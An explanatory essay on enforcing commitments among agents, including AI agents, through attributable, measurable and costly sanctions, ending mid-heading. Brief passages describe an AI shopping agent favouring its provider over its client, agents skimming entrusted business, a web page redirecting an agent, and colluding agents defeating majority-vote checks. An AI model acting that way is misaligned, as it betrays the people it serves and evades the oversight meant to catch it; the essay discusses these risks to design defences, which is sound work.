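# Enforcing commitments among autonomous agents: why violations must be attributable, measurable and costly

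## What does it mean to enforce a commitment between agents?

Enforcing a commitment means ensuring that an agent does what it promised another agent, even when it would benefit from breaking the promise. An agent is anything that chooses its own actions in pursuit of its own or its owner's goals: a person, a firm, or a computer program that buys, negotiates or delegates work. People and firms have used courts, deposits and reputation to enforce commitments for centuries. Companies and individuals have now begun to send programs to deal with one another, so software commitments need enforcing too. Hammond, Chan and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*, list difficulty in forming credible commitments as one of the factors that can prevent such programs, and the people who deal with them, from reaching outcomes that would benefit everyone involved.

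A common way to enforce a promise is to make an agent lose something if it breaks the promise. This deters only if the breach is attributable, measurable and costly. Someone must be able to trace the breach to the agent that committed it, establish that the agent's conduct differed from what it promised, and leave the agent worse off than if it had kept the promise.

### Why a bare promise changes nothing

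The standard model of the problem is the prisoner's dilemma, a game that Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher studied at the RAND Corporation in 1950. It is named after a story about two prisoners, each tempted to confess at the other's expense. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* (1997) also gives a version about trade, which suits promises better. Bill's cap is blue and Rose's is red, but each of them likes the other's colour better. Without seeing what the other does, each decides whether to hand over their cap or keep it. Suppose each values their own cap at 1, the cap they would prefer at 3, both caps together at 5, and having no cap at 0. These numbers are payoffs, which measure how good an outcome is for an agent, counting everything that agent cares about.

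| | Bill hands over his cap | Bill keeps his cap |
|---|---|---|
| **Rose hands over her cap** | Rose 3, Bill 3 | Rose 0, Bill 5 |
| **Rose keeps her cap** | Rose 5, Bill 0 | Rose 1, Bill 1 |

Game theorists call handing over the cap "cooperating" and keeping it "defecting". If Bill cooperates, Rose gets 3 by cooperating and 5 by defecting. If Bill defects, she gets 0 by cooperating and 1 by defecting. So she does better by keeping her cap whatever Bill does, and she can work this out without knowing anything about his payoffs or character. Bill is in the same position, so they both keep their caps and get 1 each, although a swap would have given them 3 each.

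Mutual defection is an equilibrium, meaning that neither agent can gain by changing only its own choice. The swap is not an equilibrium, because either agent could raise its payoff from 3 to 5 by keeping a cap.

Suppose Bill and Rose first promise each other the swap. If Rose then keeps her cap, that is a deviation, an action that departs from her commitment ("violation" and "breach" mean the same thing). The promises don't change the payoffs in the table. If she expects Bill to keep his promise, breaking hers raises her payoff from 3 to 5, so the temptation is 2. If she expects him to cheat, breaking hers still leaves her 1 better off. Bill can work this out too, so he has no reason to believe her.

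*Open Problems in Cooperative AI* (Dafoe, Hughes and colleagues, 2020) uses the game to illustrate commitment problems, which arise when agents cannot make credible promises or threats. The players already have all the relevant information, so better understanding or communication would not help them. A binding promise would solve the problem. If Bill could bind himself to hand over his cap if and only if Rose hands over hers, Rose would get 3 by handing hers over and 1 by keeping it, so she would hand it over.

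The same gap exists between artificial agents that bargain. *Commitment To Cooperation With Self-Negotiated Contracts* (2026) describes a game in which players spend a chip to move onto a tile and can agree to pay for each other's moves. These agreements are not binding, so an agent that helps first may get nothing back, and agents become reluctant to rely on future cooperation. The paper's remedy is a contract that the agents negotiate before anyone moves or trades. Some contracts are code that runs automatically, while others are written in ordinary language and interpreted by a judge when they have to be applied.

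People sometimes do better than the table predicts. Flood and Dresher had two colleagues play a game of this kind a hundred times, and the players did not defect in every round. Repetition may have given them reasons to cooperate that a single round lacks, or they may have cared about things that the experimenters' payoffs left out. Someone who would be ashamed to cheat gets less than 5 from cheating. So the claim that a bare promise changes nothing holds for agents that give no weight to having promised, and how many agents are like that is an empirical question.

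### Commitments, monitoring and sanctions

A commitment is one agent's stated undertaking to another to do or not do something under given conditions, such as "I will send the cap on Friday if you have paid by Thursday". Game theorists often use the word only for an undertaking that already binds. In the weaker sense used here, an agent can break a commitment, which is why enforcement is needed. A commitment can also be to do something harmful. Bidders who promise each other to hold down the price at an auction have the same problem as Bill and Rose, and Dafoe and colleagues warn that tools for cooperation can serve this sort of collusion. Hammond and colleagues likewise include threats and extortion among the dangers of commitment.

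An agent is autonomous to the extent that it chooses its actions without someone approving each one. Venkatraman and Singh, in *Verifying Compliance with Commitment Protocols*, considered open settings such as the internet, where agents act more or less autonomously and outsiders do not know how they work inside. An agent may also act for a person or organisation, called its principal, and it may not be obvious whose interests it is serving. Ciliberto, Rudi and Tassi (2026), in *Proof-Carrying Contracts*, give the example of a client who hires another company's program to shop for them. The program might complete the task while favouring its provider's products over better ones, and the client may be unable to inspect how it chose.

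Monitoring is the process that produces evidence about what agents did. It is imperfect when the evidence can mislead. For example, a buyer whose parcel never arrives cannot tell from that alone whether the seller never posted it or the courier lost it. A sanction is any loss that someone imposes because an agent was found to have deviated. It may be a fine, a forfeited deposit, exclusion from a market, or the loss of a customer's business.

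Many sanctions arrive late, so their effect depends on how much the agent cares about the future. The discount factor, δ, measures this. It is the weight, between 0 and 1, that an agent puts on a payoff in the next period relative to the same payoff now. With a δ of 0.9, losing 3 next period counts as a loss of 2.7 today. With a δ of 0.1, it counts as a loss of only 0.3. Impatience is only one reason for a low δ. John Nash, commenting on a draft of Flood's report on the experiment, pointed out that discounting future payoffs at a fixed rate is equivalent to a fixed chance that the game ends after each round. Even a patient agent therefore has little to fear from next month's sanction if it expects to disappear next week.

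### Prevention, sanction and willing compliance

One way to make Rose keep her promise is to remove her chance to break it. If both caps go into a box that swaps them and opens only when both are inside, neither party can leave with two. Dafoe and colleagues call a device that removes an option "hard", as when an invading army burns its boats so that it cannot retreat. Ciliberto and colleagues propose something similar for AI agents, in which a program carries out an agent's request only after checking a proof that the request respects the contract.

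A "soft" device leaves Rose free to cheat but changes what she gets from it. Suppose she is certain to lose 3 whenever she promises her cap and then keeps it. If Bill cooperates, she now gets 2 by cheating and 3 by keeping her word. If Bill cheats, she gets −2 by cheating and 0 by keeping her word. Handing over the cap is now better for her whatever Bill does. The loss can come from a damaged reputation as well as from a court. Dafoe and colleagues describe reputation as an asset that an agent puts up as collateral and partly forfeits if it cheats.

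Or Rose may not want to cheat. If she cares about Bill's payoff as much as her own, the swap is worth 6 to her and cheating him is worth 5. If he cheats, handing over her cap is still worth 5 to her, and keeping it is worth 2. So she will hand over her cap whatever Bill does, without a box or a fine. Developers aim at something like this when they train AI systems to follow human intentions and values. Ciliberto and colleagues object that training can make compliance more likely but cannot guarantee it, because an agent may make mistakes or a malicious web page may redirect it.

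Agents that seem willing to cooperate may also be willing only in some circumstances. *Identity, Incentives, and Cooperative Behavior for AI* (2026) separates how far agents want to cooperate from whether conditions allow them to. It describes agents whose goals are well aligned but who value cooperation only as a means, so they help one another only when they predict that helping will advance the shared goal. Hammond and colleagues point out that aligning each agent with its own principal does not prevent conflict if the principals' interests diverge. A program wholly devoted to Rose, with no interests of its own, would keep her cap and take Bill's. The dilemma requires two agents with different goals, but those goals need not be selfish.

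*Resolving social dilemmas with minimal reward transfer* (2023) divides the field differently, into social pressure and reputation, legal contracts, and smart contracts, which are code that runs when predetermined conditions are met. Social pressure and legal contracts both work by sanction. A smart contract can either prevent a breach, by exchanging two assets in a single step, or punish one, by confiscating a deposit afterwards.

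Sanctions are attractive because they require little beforehand. Prevention requires control over the promised action, and relying on goodwill requires some knowledge of the other party's motives. With a working sanction, two strangers can trade without such control or knowledge, as long as evidence emerges afterwards and each has something to lose. Ciliberto and colleagues credit legal contracts, and the institutions that enforce them, with making cooperation possible among people who do not know one another's intentions.

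They doubt that this carries over to AI agents. The law does not generally recognise such an agent as a person that must answer for a breach, a legal duty would not by itself give a program a reason to comply, and compensation cannot undo every harm. The third objection also applies to human promises, and is a reason to prefer prevention wherever the damage would be irreversible. The first two are weaker when a sanction reaches the people or companies behind the program, who, as the same authors note, may remain liable.

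*Deliberative Curation* (2026), a set of rules for knowledge bases that many agents maintain together, combines the two approaches. Its warnings and restrictions are meant to deter attentive human operators and agents that remember past events. Stateless agents carry nothing over from one session to the next, so warnings don't deter them, and the rules add technical enforcement. It is unclear how much of this added enforcement will be needed. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (2025) lists as an open research question which other commitment devices would still be necessary if future agents respond to legal incentives.

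### The three conditions on a sanction

Violations need to be attributable, measurable and costly only when sanctions enforce the commitment. The box with the two caps works without anyone knowing who would have cheated, and Rose needs no penalty if she cares about Bill. A sanction can meet any two of the three conditions and still fail the third.

Five flatmates agree that each will wash their own pans by midnight or pay 20 euros into the kitchen fund. In the morning there is a dirty pan in the sink. The rule is clear and the fine is large enough to matter, but nobody can tell whose pan it is, so the breach is not attributable. Fining all five would not help much, because a flatmate who had washed up would pay the same as the one who had not.

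A builder signs a contract to finish a roof "in good time", with a penalty for lateness. Everyone knows who the builder is, and the penalty is large enough to hurt. Three months later the roof is half done. The owner says this is late, and the builder says it is normal for the season. Neither can prove the other wrong because the contract doesn't define "late", so a breach can't be measured.

A caterer takes a deposit of 100 euros for a wedding on a Saturday and agrees to pay back double if she cancels. Another client then offers her a job on the same day that would earn her 500 euros more. She cancels, returns the deposit plus another 100 euros, and is 400 euros better off. The first client can tell that the agreement was broken and who broke it, but the penalty was too small to deter the caterer. In the game with the caps, a fine of 1 would fail in the same way, because Rose would get 4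 by cheating and 3 by keeping her word.

These cases are simple because each has only one flaw and involves no uncertainty. When evidence is uncertain, the loss must be large enough to make up for the chance that the violator escapes it. *A Repeated-Game Framework for Incentives in Decentralized Infrastructure Protocols* (2026) expresses this trade-off as a single inequality.

The three conditions organize results from three bodies of work. They are not a theorem and have no single canonical source. The theory of repeated games explains when the prospect of future losses can make an agent keep its commitments. Contract theory covers what parties can write into an agreement and later prove to a court. The economics of deterrence covers how large and how likely a penalty must be to outweigh the gain from an offence.

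## Why does deterrence need attribution, measurement and cost together?

An agent tempted to break a promise can compare what it would gain with what it would expect to lose. The economics of deterrence starts from this comparison. In *Crime and Punishment*, first published in 1968, Becker (1974) assumed that people commit an offence when they expect more from it than from using their time and resources in other ways. For someone indifferent to risk, the expected punishment is the probability of conviction multiplied by the size of the punishment. Such a person has nothing to gain from the offence if this product is at least as large as the gain from committing it. A 10% chance of a 500-euro fine therefore deters them as well as a 50% chance of a 100-euro fine.

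This condition counts only the punishment of people who actually offended. Monitoring also produces false alarms, so an agent that keeps its promise may still lose something. Call the gain from deviating g and the sanction L. An agent that deviates gets g, minus L times the chance of a sanction after a deviation. An agent that complies loses L times the chance of a sanction without one. Complying is at least as good when

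**detection gap × L ≥ g**

The detection gap is how much more likely an agent is to be sanctioned if it deviates than if it complies. If agents that deviate face a 50% chance of a fine and agents that comply face a 30% chance, the fine deters only as well as a 20% chance would with no false alarms. Attribution and measurement determine the gap, and cost determines L.

Designers of systems for AI agents have begun to use the same inequality. In *BE-CTDE* (2026), a scheme for groups of learning agents, each agent puts up a deposit and loses it if the monitoring system flags its behaviour. Agents that aren't flagged get their deposit back with a reward, plus a share of what the flagged agents lost. A flagged agent therefore loses the reward as well as its deposit. If that reward doesn't depend on whether the agent deviated, the condition becomes gap × (deposit + reward) ≥ gain. According to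 the paper, however, the reward may well depend on it, since one agent's conduct can change which of its peers are flagged. An agent that got its peers flagged would receive a share of their deposits.

### An example with twenty firms

Twenty firms share a warehouse, and each has promised not to take the others' stock. A firm that steals gains 10. Stocktaking raises an alarm with probability 0.9 after a theft and 0.05 otherwise. After an alarm, an investigator studies the camera footage and names one firm, which pays a fine of 100. If there was a theft, the investigator names the thief with probability 0.95. If the alarm was false, the investigator is equally likely to name any of the firms. These numbers are illustrative.

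If we assume for now that the other nineteen firms are honest, a firm that steals pays the fine with probability 0.9 × 0.95 = 0.855. If it doesn't steal, it pays with probability 0.05 ÷ 20 = 0.0025. The difference is 0.8525, so stealing raises the firm's expected fines by 85.25, far more than the 10 it gains.

With n firms, an alarm probability of d after a theft and f without one, and a probability a that the investigator names the thief, the condition is

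**(d × a − f/n) × L ≥ g**

Now suppose the cameras break and the investigator picks a firm at random. The alarm's reliability and the fine stay the same, but a falls to 1 in 20. Stealing now raises a firm's expected fines by only 4.25, so theft is profitable. The fine would have to exceed 235 to deter it.

| Situation | d | a | L | Expected extra fines from stealing | Smallest fine that deters |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
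| Everything works | 0.9 | 0.95 | 100 | 85.25 | 11.73 |
| Investigator guesses | 0.9 | 0.05 | 100 | 4.25 | 235.29 |
| Stocktaking misses most thefts | 0.1 | 0.95 | 100 | 9.25 | 108.11 |
| Both of these faults | 0.1 | 0.05 | 100 | 0.25 | 4,000 |
| Fine is too small | 0.9 | 0.95 | 5 | 4.26 | 11.73 |

The quantities multiply, so perfecting one does little to make up for a weakness in another. If the alarm never missed a theft but the investigator still guessed who was responsible, the smallest fine that deters would fall only from 235 to 211. A guess is also less likely to be right in a larger group, so with a hundred firms the fine would have to be at least 1,176.

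As the fine approaches zero, so does the extra loss from stealing, however good the evidence is. Poor evidence is worse in one respect, because it can reduce the extra loss to zero while there is still some chance of catching the thief. This happens when that chance falls to 0.0025, where the thief is no more likely to pay the fine than an honest firm. In the warehouse, a thief would have to be good at framing others to bring the chance that low, since even a random guess identifies the thief one time in twenty.

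So far the thief has kept what it took. *ECO/CPO-DAG* (2026), a proposal for exposing false reports in supply chains, shows that taking back the gain helps deterrence. If a lie is detected half the time and detection reverses the gain, a deposit slightly larger than the gain deters the lie. If the liar keeps the gain, the deposit must be about twice as large. In the warehouse, making the thief return the goods cuts the smallest fine that deters theft from 11.73 to 1.70. When the investigator guesses, requiring the blamed firm to return the goods cuts that fine only from 235 to 225, because the blamed firm is seldom the thief.

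The gain from cheating can also grow. *Tempting the Agent* (2026) models a market in which an AI agent can take some of the business that its clients entrust to it. The more it can take, the larger the deposit needed to deter cheating, though a fixed cost that follows misconduct reduces the deposit needed. A deposit that deters cheating on small jobs may therefore be too small for large ones. The calculation compares payoffs in a single period and leaves out the future value of a good reputation.

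### Paying for another agent's breach

If some of the other firms steal too, an honest firm may have to pay for a theft it didn't commit. Lando (2004) argued in *Does Wrongful Conviction Lower Deterrence?* that whether this weakens deterrence depends on the kind of mistake. A speed camera may misjudge a car's speed, or the police may misread the number plate in the photograph. The risk of a misjudged speed makes driving within the limit less worthwhile, since a driver who obeys may be fined anyway. But the risk of being fined for somebody else's speeding is the same whether or not the driver speeds, so it lowers both payoffs equally and doesn't affect the choice between them.

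Garoupa and Rizzolli (2012), in *Wrongful Convictions Do Lower Deterrence*, replied that when a court convicts the wrong person of a real offence, it also lets the actual offender go free. In their example, an offender has a 50% chance of a 50-dollar fine, so offending costs 25 dollars on average. If everyone, guilty or innocent, also has a 10% chance of being fined for someone else's offence, then by Lando's reasoning offending still costs 25 dollars more than staying honest. But if these mistakes cut the chance of correctly convicting the offender to 40%, the difference falls to 20 dollars.

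Garoupa and Rizzolli's argument holds in the warehouse because the investigator names only one firm per alarm, so blaming a bystander means sparing the thief. A low value of a describes this kind of error. Lando's result holds when the thief would have escaped anyway. Blaming a bystander is then still unjust, but it doesn't change the penalty the thief can expect.

Lando considered that a wrongful conviction might end the search for the real offender, but estimated that the effect was small. He assumed that courts convict the wrong person for one offence in ten, and that 30% of the real offenders in those cases would have been found if the search had continued. On those assumptions, avoiding every such mistake would raise an offender's chance of punishment by only about three percentage points. That estimate may be reasonable for ordinary criminal courts, but it doesn't apply to a group of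 agents that nobody can tell apart, where a random guess among twenty is wrong 95% of the time.

The chance of naming the right agent also depends on how the others behave. *Deterrence with Imperfect Attribution* (Baliga, Bueno de Mesquita and Wolitzky, 2020) models several possible attackers and a defender who wants to retaliate only against the guilty one. If one attacker becomes more aggressive, the defender suspects it more after every attack and the others less. The others then have less to fear, so they attack more often too. According to American officials, Russian military intelligence routed its attack on the opening ceremony of the 2018 Winter Olympics through North Korean internet addresses. North Korea was already a plausible suspect because of its earlier hacking. In the warehouse, if one firm were known for stealing, the other nineteen could steal with less risk of being blamed.

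### Deposits and future income

A fine is an immediate loss, but an agent that expects to stay can also lose future income. *A Repeated-Game Framework for Incentives in Decentralized Infrastructure Protocols*, a preprint by Mustafa Qazi of the investment firm Volt Capital, combines the two penalties. It concerns networks whose independent providers supply storage, wireless coverage or computing power for a reward. Every period, each provider passes or fails an audit. A provider that fails loses part or all of its deposit, a penalty called slashing, and goes on probation, where it earns less.

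To see when honest service pays, suppose that a provider cheats once and then goes back to behaving honestly. It gains something now, and its chance of failing the audit rises by the detection gap. Failing costs it the slashed deposit today and some income later, which it discounts by δ. Cheating once doesn't pay if

**slashed deposit + δ × lost future value ≥ gain ÷ detection gap**

This is the same inequality as before with both sides divided by the gap. It has to hold for every way of cheating and in all the conditions a provider may face, so Qazi takes the highest value of gain divided by gap and calls it the deterrence ratio. If the combined loss reaches this ratio even for the provider with the least standing to lose, cheating once is never profitable. If the loss falls short, cheating is profitable in some situation. Repeated cheating needs no separate test when payoffs are bounded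 and agents discount the future, because a series of breaches can then be profitable only if some single breach, followed by a return to compliance, is also profitable.

A breach with a small gain can be harder to deter than one with a large gain. Suppose a storage provider could delete all its customers' files, saving 10 and raising its chance of failing a check by 0.8. The ratio of savings to added risk is 12.5. Deleting a few files that nobody opens might save only 1 but raise the chance of failing by 0.04. That ratio is 25, so deterring the smaller breach takes twice the sanction.

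Qazi's example uses a deterrence ratio of 20, a maximum deposit of 10 and a δ of 0.95. The deposit covers half of what is needed, and lost income must cover the rest. If one passed audit ends probation, the provider loses only the difference in pay for one period. That difference has to be about 10.5, since 0.95 × 10.5 is roughly 10.

The theorem rests on strong assumptions. The rules must be fixed in advance and carried out by code, so that nobody has to decide whether punishing is worthwhile. Auditors must report truthfully. A provider must be able to replace a slashed deposit at once, and must not be able to escape probation cheaply under a new name. The preprint derives these conditions but doesn't test them on a working network. It mentions Filecoin, a storage network that slashes deposits when providers fail to prove that they hold the data, and Helium, whose wireless hotspots check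 one another's coverage. Qazi writes that both have suffered substantial attacks by providers who faked their locations or bought their own services.

### When no sanction is large enough

If a profitable breach doesn't raise the chance of failing an audit, no deposit or reward can deter it. This is the preprint's impossibility result, and it follows from the inequality. When the detection gap is zero, gap × L is zero whatever L is, so it can't match the gain from the breach. When the gap is negative, a larger sanction makes breaching more attractive, because the honest agent is more likely to be sanctioned.

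Qazi expects this problem to be most serious where auditors can only sample a provider's output. A company that sells answers from an expensive AI model might secretly run a cheaper one. As the cheaper model's answers become harder to distinguish from the expensive model's, the gap approaches zero and the deterrence ratio grows without limit. He advises designers of such networks to work on verification first.

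Collusion can also prevent detection. *AgentCity* (2026), a proposal for governing economies of AI agents, has three agents do the same task and compares their results by majority vote. If two of them collude, they form the majority, and the probability of detecting them is zero. The paper also gives different detection probabilities for different ways of cheating. For agents that manipulate the timing of their work, the probability ranges from about zero at one level of checking to over 0.9 at another. A single average could hide a low probability of detection for the method an agent would actually choose.

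The impossibility result applies only when sanctions depend solely on whether an agent passes or fails. For example, an honest program might answer too slowly in 5% of audits but never invent an answer, while a cheating program is always fast but invents its answer in 5% of them. Both fail equally often, so a fine for failing can't deter cheating. A large enough fine for invented answers alone can, because it uses evidence that was already in the audits but that the pass/fail rule discarded.

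### How far a larger sanction can replace better evidence

As long as the gap is positive, a larger sanction can in principle make up for a smaller gap. Becker pointed out that catching and convicting people requires police and courts, while a fine only transfers money. If offenders are indifferent to risk, a society can therefore save money without increasing crime by catching fewer offenders and fining them more. In the extreme case, it would catch almost nobody and impose enormous fines. Becker suggested that this saving helps explain why English-speaking countries in the eighteenth and nineteenth centuries convicted few offenders but punished them severely.

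Real offenders may not accept the trade at that rate. Becker cites studies of seven felonies in the United States that found that the probability of conviction usually had a larger effect than the severity of punishment. In his model, this means offenders like risk. A low discount factor could produce the same pattern, because the extra years of a longer prison sentence come at its end.

Raising sanctions to make up for less frequent checks harms honest agents less than raising them to make up for less accurate checks. Qazi shows that auditing half as often doubles the sanction required, if agents can't predict audits. In the warehouse, the smallest fine that deters would rise from 11.73 to 23.46, but an honest firm's expected loss would stay at about 0.03 per period because half as many audits produce half as many false alarms. When the investigator guesses, the smallest fine that deters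 costs an honest firm 0.59 per period, twenty times as much. If a theft occurs, there is an 85.5% chance that an innocent firm pays 235 for it.

An agent also can't lose more than it has. A firm with assets of 50 can't pay a fine of 235, and raising the fine further wouldn't deter it any more. Unless the whole group is fined, the only way to deter the firm is to improve the evidence. If the firm can lose only 50 and the alarm is unchanged, the investigator must identify the thief at least 22.5% of the time.

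Large sanctions also affect honest agents. In Qazi's model, providers stay only if their rewards cover both the deposits they expect to lose through false alarms and the cost of tying up their money. Otherwise the sanction drives out the agents it was meant to protect. Those who stay may become too cautious. Lando describes how drivers who fear a faulty speed measurement may drive well below the limit.

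Mistakes can weaken a sanction that works through reputation. Mungan (2017) points out in *Wrongful Convictions, Deterrence, and Stigma Dilution* that people learn less about someone from a criminal record when courts often convict the innocent. If customers know that the warehouse investigator guesses, they have little reason to avoid a firm he names. Bad evidence then reduces L as well as the detection gap.

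Whoever imposes the sanction may also hesitate. In the model by Baliga and colleagues, a defender loses by retaliating against the wrong attacker, so it holds back when the evidence is too weak. Better information can therefore weaken deterrence. Reducing false alarms always helps, but detecting more attacks whose source is hard to identify can backfire, and so can seeking too much certainty about who was responsible. The defender does better by committing to a policy in advance, as in Qazi's code. The best policy may still be to retaliate less than it would without that commitment when it is especially unclear who attacked.

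## How can a violation be traced to the participant who committed it?

The warehouse example assumed how often the investigator named the right firm. In practice this depends on what people can observe, and sometimes they see only what a group has produced together. Holmström (1982) studied this case in *Moral Hazard in Teams*. A team's income depends on everyone's effort, but nobody can see anyone else's effort, so each member is tempted to leave the work to the others. Holmström showed that if the team divides exactly what it earns among its members, no way of dividing it removes this temptation.

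### When only the joint result is visible

Suppose three partners run a workshop and share its income equally. Together they do best if each works every hour that earns the workshop more than the least he would accept for working it. If each partner's last such hour earns 60 euros, and the least he would accept is just under 60, he won't work it, because he receives only 20.

To keep him at work, the sharing rule must cut his pay by almost 60 when income falls by 60. But nobody knows which partner left early, so the rule has to cut everyone's pay by that much, or almost 180 in total. A rule that pays out exactly what comes in can cut total pay by only 60. *Moral hazard in teams* (Border, 2004), a set of lecture notes on Holmström's paper, gives the full proof, which covers every sharing rule, including those with fines and sudden jumps in pay.

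The proof relies on partners being able to reduce their effort a little at a time. If a partner could only work all day or stay away, and his absence cost the workshop 200 while saving him 60, equal shares would be enough to make him work, because his third of the loss would be almost 67.

The partners can also solve the problem if they are willing to give up some of their income. Suppose each gets a wage that more than covers his effort when the workshop reaches its target, and nothing when it misses. Anyone who leaves early loses his whole wage, and nobody has to find out who it was. A fine on all five flatmates could deter them from leaving dirty pans in the same way. A flatmate who expects the other four to wash up would pay 20 euros for leaving his own pan. But if he expects someone else to leave a pan in the sink anyway, he will be fined whether or not he washes his own, so the fine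 gives him no reason to wash it.

Rasmusen (1987), in *Moral hazard in risk-averse teams*, points out another difficulty. Once the workshop has missed its target, all three partners would rather cancel the agreement and share what they earned. They can prevent this by promising the forfeited income to an outsider, who will then insist on receiving it. Holmström saw this as a reason for firms to have owners who are partly separate from the workers. But Rasmusen notes that an outsider who collects when the team fails has an interest in its failure. Using a program to destroy the forfeited money would avoid this conflict of interest.

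If the partners dislike risk, they may not need an outsider. Rasmusen describes a "scapegoat" contract, which fines one randomly chosen member after a poor result and divides the money among the others. A "massacre" contract fines everyone except one randomly chosen member, who receives everything. On average the team loses nothing beyond the missing output, but members who are sufficiently afraid of risk, or have enough to lose, will work to avoid the gamble. Rasmusen proves that, for identical agents, if any rule that shares out the whole output works, the massacre contract works too.

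### When bad luck looks like cheating

So far we have assumed that a poor result proves somebody shirked. If bad luck can cause the same result, penalizing the whole group will also punish groups in which everyone worked.

Radner, Myerson and Maskin (1986) examined this problem in *An Example of a Repeated Partnership Game with Discounting and with Uniformly Inefficient Equilibria*. The partners in their example see only the joint output, but they work together repeatedly, so they can punish a bad result by cooperating less in future. If they discount the future at all, they still lose at least a fixed amount compared with full cooperation, however patient they are. They can avoid this loss only if they give the distant future the same weight as the present.

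An example shows why patience doesn't help. Every month Ana designs a machine and Ben assembles it. If it works, they sell it for 20 and split the money. Working costs each of them 4. The machine has an 80% chance of working if neither shirks, 50% if one does and 20% if both do. Each therefore expects to net 4 a month if neither shirks and 2 if both do. If only one shirks, the shirker expects 5 and the other expects 1.

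| | Machine works | Machine fails |
|---|---|---|
| **Both work** | 0.8 | 0.2 |
| **Only Ana shirks** | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| **Only Ben shirks** | 0.5 | 0.5 |

Suppose the partners respond to a failure by both shirking for a while. Shirking gains a partner 1 and raises the chance of failure by 0.3, so to deter it, the punishment must reduce each partner's payoff by at least 1 ÷ 0.3, or about 3.33, in today's terms. But the machine also fails 20% of the time when both work, so even the smallest sufficient punishment takes 0.2 × 3.33, or about 0.67 a month, from each honest partner. Each then averages 3.33 a month instead of 4. More patient partners can use a shorter punishment, but it must still reduce each partner's payoff by at least 3.33 in today's terms.

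Punishing only Ana after a failure would avoid some of this waste, but Ben could then shirk without being punished. He would have even more reason to shirk if Ana had to compensate him after every failure. Because the two bottom rows of the table are identical, no payment between the partners can deter Ana from shirking without encouraging Ben to shirk.

Now suppose they can tell whether a fault lies in the design or the assembly.

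| | Machine works | Design fault | Assembly fault |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Both work** | 0.8 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| **Only Ana shirks** | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.1 |
| **Only Ben shirks** | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.4 |

Ana can now pay Ben 3.34 after every design fault, and he can pay her the same after every assembly fault. The machine is no more reliable than before, and a design fault doesn't prove that Ana shirked. But shirking raises her chance of paying by 0.3, which costs her slightly more than the 1 she gains. When both work, they pay each other equally often, so the payments cancel out on average and they keep the full 4.

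Fudenberg, Levine and Maskin (1994), in *The Folk Theorem with Imperfect Public Information*, called the general condition pairwise identifiability. It requires that no player can imitate the effect of another's deviation, even by deviating only some of the time. If Ben's shirking raised the chance of failure to only 40%, the first table would have different rows for Ana and Ben. But Ana could also produce a 40% failure rate by shirking two months out of three, so a long record of failures wouldn't show which of them was responsible.

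The formal condition uses two lists. One gives the signal probabilities for each of Ana's possible actions while Ben works, and the other does the same for Ben's actions while Ana works. The rank of a list is the size of the largest set of its rows in which no row can be built by adding and subtracting multiples of the others. The condition holds when the rank of the combined list equals the sum of the two separate ranks minus one, because the lists share the row in which both work. Here each separate list has rank 2, so the combined list must have rank 3. It has rank 2 in the first table and 3 in the second. Under this condition and some technical ones, sufficiently patient players can get as close as they like to the efficient outcome.

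### How much extra evidence is needed

The second table works because it divides one result into two kinds of failure. *Joint Production in Teams* gives a related condition for solving Holmström's problem when output has several separate measures. If each member chooses only how hard to work, a team of two generally needs at least three measures, and a larger team needs only two. An efficient rule can then share out all the output without fining anyone more than they have.

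Crude evidence about individuals can be enough. *How to share it out* (2017) finds that a noisy ranking of members' efforts can solve the team problem, even if nobody knows how large the differences are. Rasmusen suggests giving the entire output to whoever appears to have come closest to the right effort. That makes pay very unpredictable, so it suits only people who don't mind risk.

Holmström (2016) explains in his Nobel lecture, *Pay For Performance and Beyond*, that an additional signal is useful only if it adds information about what the agent did. A break-in may suggest that a householder took too few precautions. But if precautions don't affect how much burglars take once inside, the amount stolen adds no information about the householder's precautions, so an insurer should charge a fixed deductible for any break-in and cover the rest. Similarly, measuring how badly Ana and Ben's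 machine broke would help them only if design faults and assembly faults tended to differ in severity.

The simplest way to trace a violation is to check each agent separately. The storage and wireless networks in *A Repeated-Game Framework for Incentives in Decentralized Infrastructure Protocols* do this, so every failed audit can be traced to a particular provider. The framework doesn't require different actions to produce distinguishable patterns of results, because no designer could list everything a provider might do.

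### When the culprit can imitate someone else

Ana and Ben's table assumes that neither can choose what kind of fault appears. If Ben could shirk in a way that left a design fault, the evidence would point to Ana. Attackers on computer networks deliberately leave evidence that points to someone else. The model by Baliga and colleagues predicts that, other things being equal, they will imitate whoever is already most suspect. It also predicts that they will prefer to imitate attackers whose attacks are easy to detect and identify, because evidence against those attackers is more convincing.

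Investigators can make the same mistake without any deception. In 1998 the US Department of Defense initially blamed Iraq for attacks on military computers that three teenagers in San Francisco and Israel had carried out. It sent a strike team to Abu Dhabi, where the attacks appeared to originate.

Better evidence can backfire in this model, depending on what kind of evidence improves. The results below hold when the attackers know how good the defender's evidence is and the defender hasn't committed to a response in advance.

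| Change in the evidence | Effect on attacks |
|---|---|
| Detecting more attacks and always identifying who made them | Never increases them |
| Detecting more attacks, with identification as reliable as before | Never increases them |
| Missing attacks that the defender would otherwise blame on the wrong attacker | Never increases them |
| Raising fewer false alarms | Never increases them |
| Detecting more attacks that are especially hard to identify | Can increase them |
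| Refining evidence that is already strong enough to cause retaliation | Can increase them |

In one of their examples, a defender faces two possible attackers, A and B, and retaliates only when it is more than 75% sure who attacked. It misses a third of each attacker's attacks. The rest of A's attacks leave evidence pointing to A, while the rest of B's are split evenly between evidence pointing to A and evidence pointing to B. The threat of retaliation deters some attacks, so A attacks at 80% of its opportunities and B at 50%. At these rates, evidence pointing to A makes the defender 76% sure that A is guilty, and evidence pointing to B can come only from B, so the defender retaliates in both cases.

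Suppose the defender now starts detecting the attacks by A that it used to miss, but these look like B's. When evidence points to B, the defender is now only 38% sure that B attacked, so it stops retaliating against B. B then attacks whenever it can. Evidence pointing to A also becomes less convincing, because more of it comes from B's attacks. The defender is now only 62% sure when evidence points to A, so it stops retaliating altogether. Both then attack at every opportunity, and the defender deters neither, even though it detects more attacks than before.

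The last case in the table can arise with a single attacker. Suppose an alarm sounds in three quarters of periods with an attack and a quarter of periods without one. The attacker gains a third as much from an attack as it would lose from retaliation, and the defender retaliates only if it is at least 50% sure. The attacker then attacks a quarter of the time. Now suppose the defender learns to recognise code that proves the attacker's guilt, but finds it in only a quarter of attacks. Alarms without the code are more likely to be false than before, so the defender retaliates after fewer of them, and the attacker attacks a third of the time.

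Even code that imposes penalties automatically needs evidence that one agent can't plant on another.

### Why contradictory signatures prove guilt

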